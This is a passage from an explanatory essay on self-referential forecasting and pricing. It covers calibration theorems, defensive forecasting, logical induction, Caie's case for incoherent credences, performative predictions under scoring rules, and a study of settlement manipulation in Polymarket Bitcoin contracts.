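Calibrated forecasting is the oldest of the three lines of work and involves no logic. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if, for each probability she announces, it rains on about that share of the days when she announces it, for example on about 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain. David Oakes and Philip Dawid each showed in 1985 that no deterministic method of forecasting is calibrated against every sequence of events. Dawid's adversary makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one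 half. Every forecast below one half then precedes an event and every other forecast precedes none, so the calibration error is always at least 50% (*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, 2022). χₙ pays out by the same rule, with the theorem-prover in place of the adversary.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) solved this problem by drawing the forecast at random. Hart's (2015) lecture slides on the result give the example of a forecaster who announces 25% or 60% with equal probability. The adversary may know her method and her odds, but he must decide whether the event happens without seeing the draw. She can then guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever he does.

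An example shows why this helps. Suppose the event has happened ten more times than forecast on days when she announced 49%, and ten fewer times than forecast on days when she announced 51%. Today she tosses a fair coin to choose between these two forecasts.

- If the adversary makes the event happen, the surplus at 49% grows by 0.51 or the shortfall at 51% shrinks by 0.49.
- If he prevents it, the surplus at 49% shrinks by 0.49 or the shortfall at 51% grows by 0.51.

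Each possibility has a chance of one half, so her total error grows by 0.01 on average whichever he chooses. A finer grid of forecasts reduces this growth. She can always find such a pair of neighbours, because events can't happen too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%, so somewhere in between, a forecast with no shortfall is next to one with no surplus. A full proof also has to deal with records near zero, where a single day can turn a surplus into a shortfall. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) derives the main results about calibration from a general argument of this kind.

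The draw must stay hidden until the adversary has acted. If he can see the announced number, he compares it with one half, and randomising doesn't help. Likewise, a market-maker couldn't protect itself from χₙ by tossing a coin to set the price, because χₙ is about the price it actually posts. The problem doesn't arise for the oracle because the answer M receives is independent of the answers anyone else receives.

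Sham Kakade and Dean Foster weakened the test instead of hiding the forecast. Let pₜ be the forecast on day t, and let yₜ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A test function w gives each possible forecast a weight, and the forecasts pass if the average of w(pₜ) × (yₜ − pₜ) tends to 0. One test counts only forecasts below one half, so its w drops from 1 to 0 there. Dawid's adversary ensures that the forecasts fail either this test or the one that counts all the other forecasts. Kakade and Foster's deterministic method, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, passes every test with a *continuous* w, even if its forecasts are public. In their learning process, all players see the same prediction and choose their best action in response, and the joint frequencies of their actions approach mixtures of Nash equilibria.

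### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns tests into bets. Each day a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of shares in the event he will buy if the forecast is p, with negative values for sales. The forecaster then chooses p before the outcome is known. If S(p) is zero for some p, she announces that p. If S is always positive she announces 1, and if it is always negative she announces 0. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that never reaches zero has the same sign everywhere, so one of these options is always available, and Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever the outcome.

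This is the market-maker's argument for a single sentence, eleven years before logical induction. The forecaster achieves calibration by choosing an opponent who would get rich if she were badly calibrated, then making forecasts that keep him from profiting. Suppose a bettor stakes 1% of his capital on the event when the forecast is near 70%, and his stake tapers smoothly to either side. If the event happens too often on those days, his capital grows exponentially. Now suppose Skeptic's order combines the orders of 200 such bettors with equal starting capital, some buying and some selling, each watching a different part of the scale. Their total capital never exceeds its starting value, so no bettor can have more than 200 times what he began with. After the equivalent of 100,000 days of full stakes near 70%, the bound from Vovk and colleagues implies that the event has happened at most about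 1.5 percentage points more often than forecast.

They also give a simplified version that needs no list of bettors. With yᵢ and pᵢ as the past outcomes and forecasts, it looks for a forecast p at which

Σ exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²) × (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The sum adds up past errors, with more weight on those from forecasts close to p, and σ controls how close they need to be. If similar forecasts have been too low, the sum is positive and the forecast moves up. Repeatedly halving the interval finds p quickly, and ten halvings were enough for the experiments. On 1,000 random bits, the results were almost indistinguishable from Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits. The next 1,000 bits were zeros, and the forecasts soon fell. The 1,000 after that were ones, and the forecasts rose again but slowed around one half.

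Against Dawid's adversary, with σ = 0.01 and a first forecast of 0%, the formula gives 0, 100, 50, 25, 38, 44 and 47% on the first seven days. Vovk and colleagues point out that the forecasts must tend to 50% if the tests include arbitrarily narrow ones around every point. The event still happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%, but neither a continuous test nor an observer who reads the forecasts to finite precision can detect this pattern.

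Passing such tests doesn't require much knowledge. To keep the total of all errors no larger than 1, the forecaster only has to announce 100% when more events have happened than the sum of her forecasts, and 0% when fewer have. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the whole method as correcting past mistakes rather than foreseeing the future, and shows that it achieves many kinds of calibration. The value of the forecasts depends on the tests. The traders in logical induction are a far more demanding set of tests, since they include every efficiently computable strategy and can look for any pattern an efficient program can find.

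The forecaster's task is also easier than the market-maker's. She sets one number a day and learns the outcome before setting the next, so halving an interval is enough. The market-maker sets many prices together, and some of its sentences stay unsettled for a very long time or forever. Having more than two possible outcomes complicates even the forecaster's task. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version of the guarantee for much richer sets of outcomes than yes and no, but *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* argues that even calibration against continuous tests is hard to compute in general.

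### Noise and continuity

Randomising the forecast and smoothing the test are closely related. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) proves a theorem for each method, and derives the proof for the randomised method from the proof for the continuous one by "blurring" the bettor's moves. It traces the continuous method back to Leonid Levin.

The trader who buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above illustrates the connection. Suppose the forecaster chooses a price p and then adds uniform random noise of up to 2 cents either way. At p = 49 cents, the final price is below 50 cents three times out of four, so the trader buys half a share on average. In general, her average order is (0.5 − p)/0.02, with p in dollars, capped at plus or minus 1. This matches the order of trader A, who followed a ramp, so the noise turns a jump into a ramp without restricting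 the trader.

The forecaster can then choose p = 50 cents, where the average order is zero. The trader still gains 1 cent a day on average, whether or not the event happens, because she buys at an average of 49 cents and sells at an average of 51. Dawid's adversary gains at least 50 cents a day against a forecast without noise. Halving the noise halves the trader's gain. As with the coin, this works only if the event doesn't depend on the noise.

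| Method | What is blurred | Result for the paradox with threshold one half | Computable? | Learns over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-interval reflection | What P implies about its own exact values | Probability exactly 1/2 | No | No |
| Reflective oracle | The answer when a probability equals the threshold | The program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2 | No, but some are limit-computable | The oracle doesn't, but agents that use it can |
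| Randomised forecasts | The announced forecast | Random forecasts on both sides of 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Defensive forecasting | The tests | Forecasts tend to 1/2 | Yes, and quickly for one yes-or-no event a day | Yes |
| Logical induction | The traders' response to prices | Prices tend to 1/2 | Yes, but far too slowly to use | Yes, including about sentences not yet proved |

### Is blurring necessary?

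Each framework needs some blurring to work. Closed intervals make the reflection principle contradictory, an oracle that never randomises can't handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, and Dawid's adversary defeats every deterministic forecaster who faces sharp tests. A reasoner therefore can't simultaneously post a single definite number for every sentence, let sentences refer to that number exactly, and withstand every sharp test. Blurring weakens the last requirement or hides the number, but other concessions are possible.

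One alternative is to restrict what sentences can refer to, as Tarski did for truth. The second logical inductor described earlier, which has enough computing power to run the first, prices the first market's paradoxical sentences near 0 or 1 dollar. If sentences could refer only to weaker markets, none would be paradoxical for the market that priced it. But then no market could price statements about itself, even harmless ones.

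Another method is to stop posting a single number. A dealer could offer to buy χ for nothing and sell it for a dollar, and nobody could profit from him, however sharp their strategy, but he would be giving no opinion about χ. A sharp comparison isn't always a problem, though. A truth-teller sentence's payout changes just as abruptly with its price, yet prices of exactly 0 and 1 dollar both match the payout. The problem arises when the payout jumps from above the price to below it, so that no price matches.

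Continuity isn't always sufficient either, because the market-maker must also be able to post fine enough prices. Suppose it may post only whole cents. Trader A follows her steeper ramp, of width 0.002, and B sells 0.3 of a share of χ at every price. Both strategies are continuous, but their orders balance at 49.94 cents, which the market-maker can't post. At 50 cents, A orders nothing, χ is false, and the market-maker pays B 15 cents for 0.3 of a worthless share. It would lose more at any other whole-cent price, so it loses at least 15 cents every day.

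## Bets that depend on the bettor's own credence

The methods so far all try to give the paradoxical sentence a probability that obeys the usual axioms, so that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Michael Caie argued in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) that a rational person should sometimes break this rule. His argument concerns credences, one person's degrees of belief, and involves no market. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) sets out the argument in detail and rejects it.

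Let S be a sentence that is true exactly when a particular person's credence in S is below one half. The diagonal lemma supplies such sentences, but they can also arise in ordinary situations. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice is very bad at pretending. So she will get the promotion exactly when her credence that she will get it is below one half.

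### The accuracy calculation

Caie uses a well-known defence of the probability axioms to argue against them. James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. One way to measure the distance is squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its sentence, where true is 1 and false is 0. A set of credences is irrational if some alternative set has a smaller error however the world turns out.

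Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads and 1 that it didn't. If we measure error by summing the squared differences between her credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), her error is 1.25 if the coin landed heads and 0.25 if it didn't. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have smaller errors in both cases, 1.125 and 0.125. For every incoherent set of credences, meaning one that breaks the probability axioms, there is another set with a smaller error in every case, and this isn't true of any coherent set.

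As Campbell-Moore presents it, Caie's argument about S has four premises:

1. The person's credences are single numbers, she knows what they are, and S is either true or false.
2. Credences are better the more accurate they are.
3. When we assess a set of credences, only its accuracy in the world that would be actual if she held them matters.
4. She should have the credences that do best on this test.

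Let x be her credence in S and y her credence in not-S.

- If x < 1/2, S is true and her error is (1 − x)² + y², which is more than 0.25.
- If x ≥ 1/2, S is false and her error is x² + (1 − y)², which is at least 0.25. It equals 0.25 only when x = 1/2 and y = 1.

The best credences are therefore 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S, which add up to 1.5. If she keeps the sum at 1, her error is 2(1 − x)² or 2x², which is never below 0.5. Campbell-Moore averages the error over the two sentences, which halves both figures without changing the comparison.

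The coin example shows why premise 3 matters. By Joyce's argument, she should move her credences from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75, because this reduces her error whether S is true or false. But the move makes S true, so her error rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

Caie's result requires Alice's chance of promotion to fall steeply as her credence rises, but it doesn't require a sharp threshold. In Greaves's version of the promotion case, the chance is one minus her credence. Her expected error is then lowest, at 0.5, when both credences are one half, so Caie's test agrees with the axioms. Suppose instead that the chance is still one half at a credence of one half, but near that point it falls by k percentage points for each percentage point her credence rises. A short calculation shows that incoherent credences do better once k exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

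### Every credence loses a bet

The Dutch book argument runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the person will buy or sell a one-dollar bet on S at a price equal to her credence. As with χ, any price for S is wrong by at least 50 cents. A bookmaker who knows her credence can tell whether the price is too high or too low, and so can make at least 50 cents for certain.

By the standard theorem, a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss only on someone whose credences are incoherent. The theorem assumes that the same worlds are possible whatever her credences are. Hacking wanted to judge bets by a wider set of worlds. Here, though, her credence determines whether S is true, so only one world is possible and any bet that loses in it is a sure loss.

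Caie suggests that someone who can't avoid a sure loss should make it as small as possible. The credences that do this depend on which bets count. The table gives the bettor's loss on one-dollar bets. In the first three columns of losses, the bookmaker chooses whether she buys or sells.

| Credences in S and not-S | S alone | Not-S alone | Both together | Buys S and sells not-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
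| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 cents | 50 cents | Nothing | 1 dollar |
| 0.5 and 1 | 50 cents | Nothing | 50 cents | 50 cents |

Exactly one of S and not-S is true, so the two bets together always pay a dollar. The bettor's loss on the pair is the difference between 1 and the sum of her credences, so it is zero only when they sum to 1. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences minimise the losses on S, on not-S and on the pair all at once. Campbell-Moore therefore uses the average loss on single bets, which again favours credences of 0.5 and 1. Counting the losses on S, on not-S and on the pair equally instead gives a tie, with both rows of the table totalling 1 dollar. Adding the last column brings the totals to 2 dollars for credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.50 dollars for 0.5 and 1, so the incoherent credences again do better.

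### Stranger recommendations

Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's accuracy test has consequences much harder to accept than a sum of 1.5:

- **Negative credences.** Take a sentence that is true exactly when her credence in it lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. The best credence is −1/4, which makes the sentence false with an error of 1/16. Any credence from 0 to 1 has an error of at least 1/4. We could simply forbid negative credences, but accuracy would no longer explain why.
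- **Different credences in equivalent sentences.** If she considers S and "S or S", her best credences are 0.5 and 0. Campbell-Moore credits Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of "Reflective Oracles", with noticing this kind of case.
- **Doubt about herself.** Let T be true exactly when her credence in T is at most one half. If she considers only T, her best credence is one half, so T is true and she is only half sure of it. But T is a claim about her own credence. Caie had also argued for incoherence on the grounds that coherence conflicts with full self-knowledge, and here his own test conflicts with it.

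The recommendation also depends on how we measure accuracy. Let D be true exactly when the bettor's credence in D is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while her credence in not-D is at least 0.2. D is then true both if she has credences of 0.5 in D and 0 in not-D, and if she has credences of 0.6 and 0.2. The first pair has a total squared error of 0.25 and the second 0.20, so the second is more accurate. If we instead add the unsquared gaps between credence and truth value, the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, and the first pair is more accurate. The average loss on single bets equals the average unsquared gap, so minimizing squared error and minimizing Dutch book losses require different credences here. In Joyce's argument, by contrast, many measures of accuracy lead to the same requirement of coherence.

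These results are awkward for Caie but don't refute him, because someone who accepts credences that sum to 1.5 might also accept unequal credences in S and "S or S".

### Judging a credence or choosing it for its effects

A more direct reply is to reject premise 3. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein argue that credences should fit the world, and that a credence is no better for changing the world to fit itself. On this view, Caie's test evaluates the act of adopting the credences, not how well they describe the world.

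Epistemic bribes show the difference between having accurate credences and having credences that fit the evidence. Suppose someone has tossed ten coins where a woman can't see them, and a mind-reader will show her the results if she becomes certain that the table in front of her doesn't exist. The false belief adds 1 to her squared error. Knowing the results removes an error of 0.25 for each coin, or 2.5 in all. Taking the bribe would make her credences more accurate overall, but she would still have just as much evidence that the table exists.

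Campbell-Moore sides with Konek and Levinstein but finds two ways to apply their idea. Suppose a person's current credences are 1/3 in S and 2/3 in not-S. She could calculate the expected error of other credences, using her current ones as the probabilities. With squared error, her current credences always have the lowest expected error, provided they are coherent. Campbell-Moore thinks this test is too lenient. Her example is Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails, but also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences can be coherent and so pass the test, although she is wrong about her own credence in heads.

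Campbell-Moore prefers to assess credences using what the person knows about herself. If her credence in S is 1/3, she knows that S is true, so the most accurate credences are 1 in S and 0 in not-S. But if she adopts them, S becomes false, and the most accurate credences are then 0 in S and 1 in not-S. Adopting those makes S true again. By this standard, the most accurate credences are always coherent, but they are never the ones she has, so she has none to settle on.

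Carr (2019) argues that accuracy supports coherence, and the standard rule for learning from evidence, only if we don't judge credences by their consequences. Defenders of Joyce's argument therefore need to defend some version of this restriction and explain why accuracy matters if it isn't a goal to bring about.

*A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* (Caie) doesn't treat bribes or incoherence as decisive objections to credal consequentialism. It compares them to the surprising verdicts of consequentialist ethics, which might be counterexamples or discoveries. Caie's own objection is that someone may be unable to conceive of some of the ways her accuracy would depend on her credences. Unless she has ruled those ways out, the expected accuracy of adopting a credence is undefined. Credal consequentialism then has to permit every credence, forbid every credence or imply no verdict, even where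 some credences are clearly more reasonable than others.

### Giving up the single number

Other replies reject the part of premise 1 that makes credences single numbers. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences like the liar are neither true nor false. Some sentences then have a range of probabilities. The bottom of the range is the sentence's probability if cases where it is neither true nor false are counted as false, and the top is its probability if they are counted as true. In the simplest model, S is neither true nor false in the only possible world, so its range runs from 0 to 1. This range resembles the prices of the dealer who would buy χ for nothing and sell it for a dollar. The drawback is that "the liar is true or the liar is not true" no longer has probability 1.

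Campbell-Moore's thesis also considers using sets of credences, an approach that keeps ordinary logic. For example, a set can contain two coherent assignments, one that gives S credence 1 and not-S credence 0, and another that reverses these values. Each assignment is the most accurate when judged by the other, so the set is stable even though neither assignment is stable alone. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational person should instead suspend judgment about such a sentence.

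In response to the Dutch book argument, Campbell-Moore recommends that people not bet at their credences in these cases. Someone who knows that her credence in S is 0.3 also knows that S is true, so she should pay up to a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if S is true. Her fair betting price therefore differs from her credence, and the bookmaker no longer has a sure profit.

This reply works only if the sentence is about the bettor's credence. Campbell-Moore notes that a sentence can also be true exactly when the bettor's fair betting price for it is below one half. The paradoxical sentence χ in a logical inductor is of this kind. A logical inductor can't separate its credences from its betting prices, because the same numbers serve as both.

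### Why the market's prices add up to a dollar

In a logical inductor, the prices of χₙ and its negation on day n must nevertheless approach a total of 1 dollar. Suppose the total is above 1.10 dollars on infinitely many days. A trader can sell Ind_0.05(total > 1.05) shares of each sentence, so that she starts selling when the total passes 1.05 dollars and sells a full share of each at 1.10. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so she owes exactly a dollar for each pair. She gains more than 5 cents a pair as soon as she sells, without waiting for the theorem-prover to settle either sentence, and her total gain grows without limit. If the total is too low, another trader can buy both sentences for less than the dollar she is sure to receive.

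If Caie's credences were posted as prices, they would total 1.50 dollars, and the seller would make 50 cents on each pair. She would make this profit whether or not χₙ is true, so it doesn't matter to her that the price determines whether it is.

The market seems to do badly by Caie's test. Its prices for χₙ and its negation both approach 50 cents, giving a combined squared error of about 0.5, twice the lowest possible. But the market can't adopt his solution, because a price of exactly 50 cents every day would make every χₙ false, so a trader could profit by always selling.

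The price must therefore keep falling on both sides of the threshold. An error of about 0.25 would then require the market to price not-χₙ at a dollar when χₙ costs 50 cents or more, and at nothing when χₙ costs less. But the market doesn't know which side its price is on. Suppose χₙ is true on half of a large set of days, and not-χₙ costs q dollars on all of them. The average squared error for not-χₙ is

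½q² + ½(1 − q)² = ¼ + (q − ½)²,

which is lowest when q is one half. Raising q to a dollar would increase the average error for the two sentences together from about 0.5 to about 0.75. For a reasoner who can't tell which side of the threshold its own price is on, the coherent prices are also the more accurate ones.

The market therefore drops the part of premise 1 that gives the reasoner exact knowledge of her own credences. It also drops premise 3, because the logical induction criterion counts a trader's gains and losses in every plausible world, not only in the world the price brings about.

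Dropping these premises doesn't refute Caie. His argument is about which credences are best to have, whereas the logical induction criterion is about which prices efficient traders can't exploit. If someone could set her credence in S to exactly one half, know that she had done so, and face no traders, she would still have a smaller error with Caie's credences. The objection from the market is stronger for people who know their own credences only roughly, since they too may be unable to tell whether their credence in S is above or below one half.

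## Contracts that pay according to a market price

A bet's price can influence whether it pays even when the bet isn't on a sentence of logic. For example, investors might look at the betting odds that a start-up will complete its funding round before deciding whether to invest. An exchange can also write a price into a contract's terms, as with the earlier contract that pays a dollar if its own closing price is below 50 cents.

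### Self-consistent prices

A price p is self-consistent if it is a fixed point of the contract's payout function f, meaning that p = f(p). A buyer then pays what the contract is worth. When the payout is uncertain, f(p) is the probability that the contract pays a dollar.

Suppose the start-up would have a 20% chance of completing its round if the market priced the contract at zero, and each extra cent on the price raises the chance by 0.4 percentage points. Then, with p in dollars,

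f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p,

and the only self-consistent price is 1/3 of a dollar. At 50 cents the chance is 40%, so traders who know f sell. At 20 cents the chance is 28%, so they buy.

Every continuous f has a self-consistent price, by the same argument used to show that the market-maker can find a price for a single sentence. By Brouwer's theorem, self-consistent prices also exist for several contracts whose payouts depend continuously on each other's prices.

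A contract whose payout jumps at some price may have no self-consistent price. One example is the contract that pays a dollar if it closes below 50 cents. The exchange could fix this by making the payout fall in a straight line from a dollar at a closing price of 49 cents to nothing at 51 cents. The self-consistent price is then 50 cents, and the contract pays 50 cents. Upward jumps don't cause this problem. If f never falls as the price rises, it has a self-consistent price however many jumps it has. The truth-teller, for example, has self-consistent prices at 0 and 1 dollar.

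In separate 1954 papers, Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, raised this question about public predictions and used continuity to show that a prediction can be correct even when people react to it. Many people then thought that such reactions would falsify any public prediction of social events. In Simon's example of an election poll, suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if no poll appeared, or if a poll put her at 50%, and that she loses 0.4 points for every point by which a published poll puts her above 50%, because some voters prefer an underdog. A pollster who publishes 56% is wrong, since she then wins 53.6%, but one who publishes 54.3% is right. The pollster has to know how voters will react to find the correct figure.

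There can also be several self-consistent predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The prediction is correct if the newspaper publishes 10%, 60% or 90%. If the newspaper kept correcting its figure, the eventual probability of a run would depend on the first figure it published. Publishing 50% makes the true probability 47.6%, so from there the figure would move down towards 10%, while from 70% it would move up towards 90%.

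It is hard to show that a real market price affects the event it is about. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, models the outcome as a function of the price and other causes, and calls the price self-fulfilling if people's reactions to it move the outcome towards it and self-defeating if they move the outcome away. One example is the US presidential debate of June 2024. On Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, the odds that Joe Biden would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% the next day. Donors and party officials may have reacted to those odds as well as to the debate. But the debate could have moved both the price and the donors by itself, and Nechepurenko accepts that the claim requires an estimate of how strongly outcomes respond to prices. Nechepurenko reviews research that finds mixed effects of forecasts on voters, and stronger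 reasons to expect effects on donors and the media.

### When the contract pays

How closely p has to match f(p) depends on when holders receive the payout.

Suppose the exchange will buy or sell the start-up contract at any time for f(p), where p is the price of the latest trade between two traders. If that price is 50 cents, f(p) is 40 cents. A trader can buy from the exchange at 40 and sell to another trader at 50, for an immediate profit with no risk. If the price is 20 cents, she can buy from another trader at 20 and sell to the exchange at 28. Such trades stop only when the price is 1/3 of a dollar, or so close to it that the profit wouldn't cover the cost of trading.

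If the exchange offered the same terms for the contract with the step at 50 cents, trading would never settle. The exchange would have to pay a dollar for every share anyone brought it after a trade at 49 cents, and give shares away after a trade at 50 cents. It would lose money until it withdrew the offer.

With delayed settlement, the price only has to match what traders expect the contract to pay. Suppose the step contract pays on Saturday according to Friday's closing price. A price of 30 cents on Monday doesn't trigger a payout, because only Friday's close counts. If traders think that close is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, 50 cents is a reasonable price on Monday, even though f(0.5) is zero. By Friday evening everyone knows the payout, and the price moves to 0 or 1 dollar.

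The closing price itself can match the expected payout only if traders can't tell, when they place their orders, which side of 50 cents it will fall on. But a trader who places an order to "buy at any price up to 49 cents" doesn't need to predict this. In a closing auction, where all trades happen at one price, the order goes through only if the close is below 50 cents, and then each share pays a dollar. Such an order acts like the discontinuous trader described earlier, so there may no longer be a price that balances the orders.

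The paradoxical sentences in a logical inductor also have delayed settlement, and there the rule against orders that jump keeps such a trader out.

### A forecaster paid for accuracy

Instead of running a market, someone could hire a single expert and pay her for accuracy. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which an expert maximizes her expected payment by reporting the probability she believes. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report gives her a lower expected payment. For example, the rule could charge her the squared error of her reported probability p, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

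The guarantee depends on the forecaster being unable to influence the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. Forecasts that do influence the event are called performative.

Suppose investors in the start-up react to the expert's published forecast in the way that they reacted to the price. If she reports p, her expected loss is

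f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

This expected loss is smallest at p = 0, where it is 0.2, compared with about 0.222 for the honest report of 1/3. She therefore does best to announce that the start-up has no chance, although she knows that it will have a one-in-five chance of succeeding once she does.

She does better by reporting 0 than by honestly reporting 1/3 because her expected loss is the sum of two parts, f(1 − f) for the uncertainty of the event and (p − f)² for the inaccuracy of her report. If she reports 1/3, the second part is zero but the first is 0.222. If she reports 0, the event becomes less likely and so more predictable. The first part falls to 0.16 and the second rises to only 0.04, for a total of 0.20.

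Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an f for which that probability is the only self-consistent report but some other report scores better. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no self-consistent report strictly between 0 and 1 is the best one. If the score is squared error and f is a straight line with nonzero slope, a self-consistent report strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if it is one half. This is why the accuracy calculation agreed with the probability axioms in the promotion example where Alice's chance was one minus her credence.

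They also limit how far the best report can be from the true probability. With squared error and two outcomes, the difference is at most the steepest slope of f times the report's distance from one half. For the start-up, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the expert's error. When f is an upward-sloping straight line, the error can approach 25 percentage points if the slope is one half. The error is smaller for steeper lines, where the best report is 0 or 1 and the event comes close to being certain. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated functions, the average distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities was 0.10.

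A different scoring rule can reduce the problem. If there are two outcomes and f has a known maximum slope, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the best report as close to the truth as they like by making the rewards grow exponentially with the reported probability. But the expert then has a very strong incentive to be accurate about some probabilities and almost none for others. In their example, an expert is paid millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and had constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

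The other remedy is to prevent the expert's influence on the event from affecting her score. If the event's probability stays fixed at the value produced by her last report while she chooses the next, she expects the best score from reporting honestly each time. Starting from 0, the expert on the start-up would report 20%, then 28%, then 31.2%, approaching 1/3. When there are several self-consistent reports, as with the bank run, the starting point can determine which one she reaches, and she has no reason to steer towards the one that would give her the best score.

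### Many small traders

A market with many traders can have much the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simple market in which each trader submits a forecast and receives a score for it. The public forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. A trader with a small share barely affects the event, so she concentrates on predicting it.

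For the start-up, suppose there are N traders with equal shares w = 1/N, all of them know f, and squared error determines their pay. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports (1 − w)/(3 − 2w).

| Number of traders | Everyone's forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 33.3% |

Having two traders removes three quarters of the expert's error, and having a hundred removes almost all of it. In general, a trader's error in equilibrium is at most proportional to her share of the capital.

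One rich trader can still distort the public forecast. The small traders then account for the distortion and predict the event correctly, so their forecasts are better than the average that the public sees. If the public followed the small traders instead, the event would depend on their forecasts, and the calculation would change. The model also covers only a single round of forecasts by traders who hold no other bets on the event. Someone who already owned 1,000 shares in the start-up contract would gain 4 dollars in expected payout for every cent she added to the public price.

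### Pushing a price across a threshold

The incentive to move a price is strongest near a threshold. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 shares of a contract that pays $1 if a reference price ends the day at 50 cents or more, and the reference price is 49.9 cents just before the close. If she can push it up by a tenth of a cent, she gains $10,000. If the payout instead rose linearly from zero at 49 cents to $1 at 51 cents, the same push would gain her only $500. A gradual payout keeps the gain proportional to the size of the push, though some incentive to push remains.

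Manipulation is less of a worry in ordinary prediction markets. A trader who bids up the price of an election contract doesn't change the votes, so better-informed traders can sell to her and collect when the election settles the contract. When a market price settles the contract, a trader who succeeds in moving that price changes the payout, and anyone who bet against her loses.

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, first posted in June 2026, Dai, Jia and Yu found evidence of such pushes around Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. These contracts settle on the price of Bitcoin, not on their own price, so they have no paradox of the kind found in χ. Traders can still change the payout by trading, as they can with self-referential contracts, but they have to do it in a different market.

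Each contract pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. During the period studied, settlement used the price at a single instant, which a service called Chainlink calculated from many exchanges' data. In the median window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket and 3.15 million dollars' worth of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Even with that much Bitcoin trading, a small last-second push to the price could often decide the result, because the price moved by less than 0.07% in half of all windows.

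Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger than before Polymarket had any contracts of this type. In the roughly 6% of windows where the contract was still priced near even just before the close, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the rest. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas movement caused by real news about Bitcoin should have lasted.

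They then classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second imbalance, about 1,600, as manipulated. When last-second trading in these windows pushed against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This figure is weaker evidence than the reversals, because heavy one-sided trading tends to move the price and so change some results, whatever its motive.

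The blockchain records which account made each trade. Dai and colleagues identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as manipulators. Those accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the others. In the manipulated windows, retail traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, without direct evidence of intent, so some of the 821 may simply have been lucky or quick.

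Dai and colleagues argue against the innocent explanation that dealers who had sold the contract bought Bitcoin to protect themselves. They say a dealer has almost nothing to protect once one side is nearly certain to win, yet pushes also occurred then. They add that a dealer would build up protection gradually during the window, whereas these orders came in a burst at the end.

The fifteen-minute contract settled under the same rule, but at its closes the last-second imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. In fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move so far from its starting price that no affordable push would change the result. In the study's model, a final push matters only if the earlier orders leave the price at the threshold or one order short of it. If each ordinary order comes from an informed trader with probability 0.4, and otherwise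 from someone who buys or sells at random, the chance of this is 50% after one order, 42% after two, and about 10% after ten.

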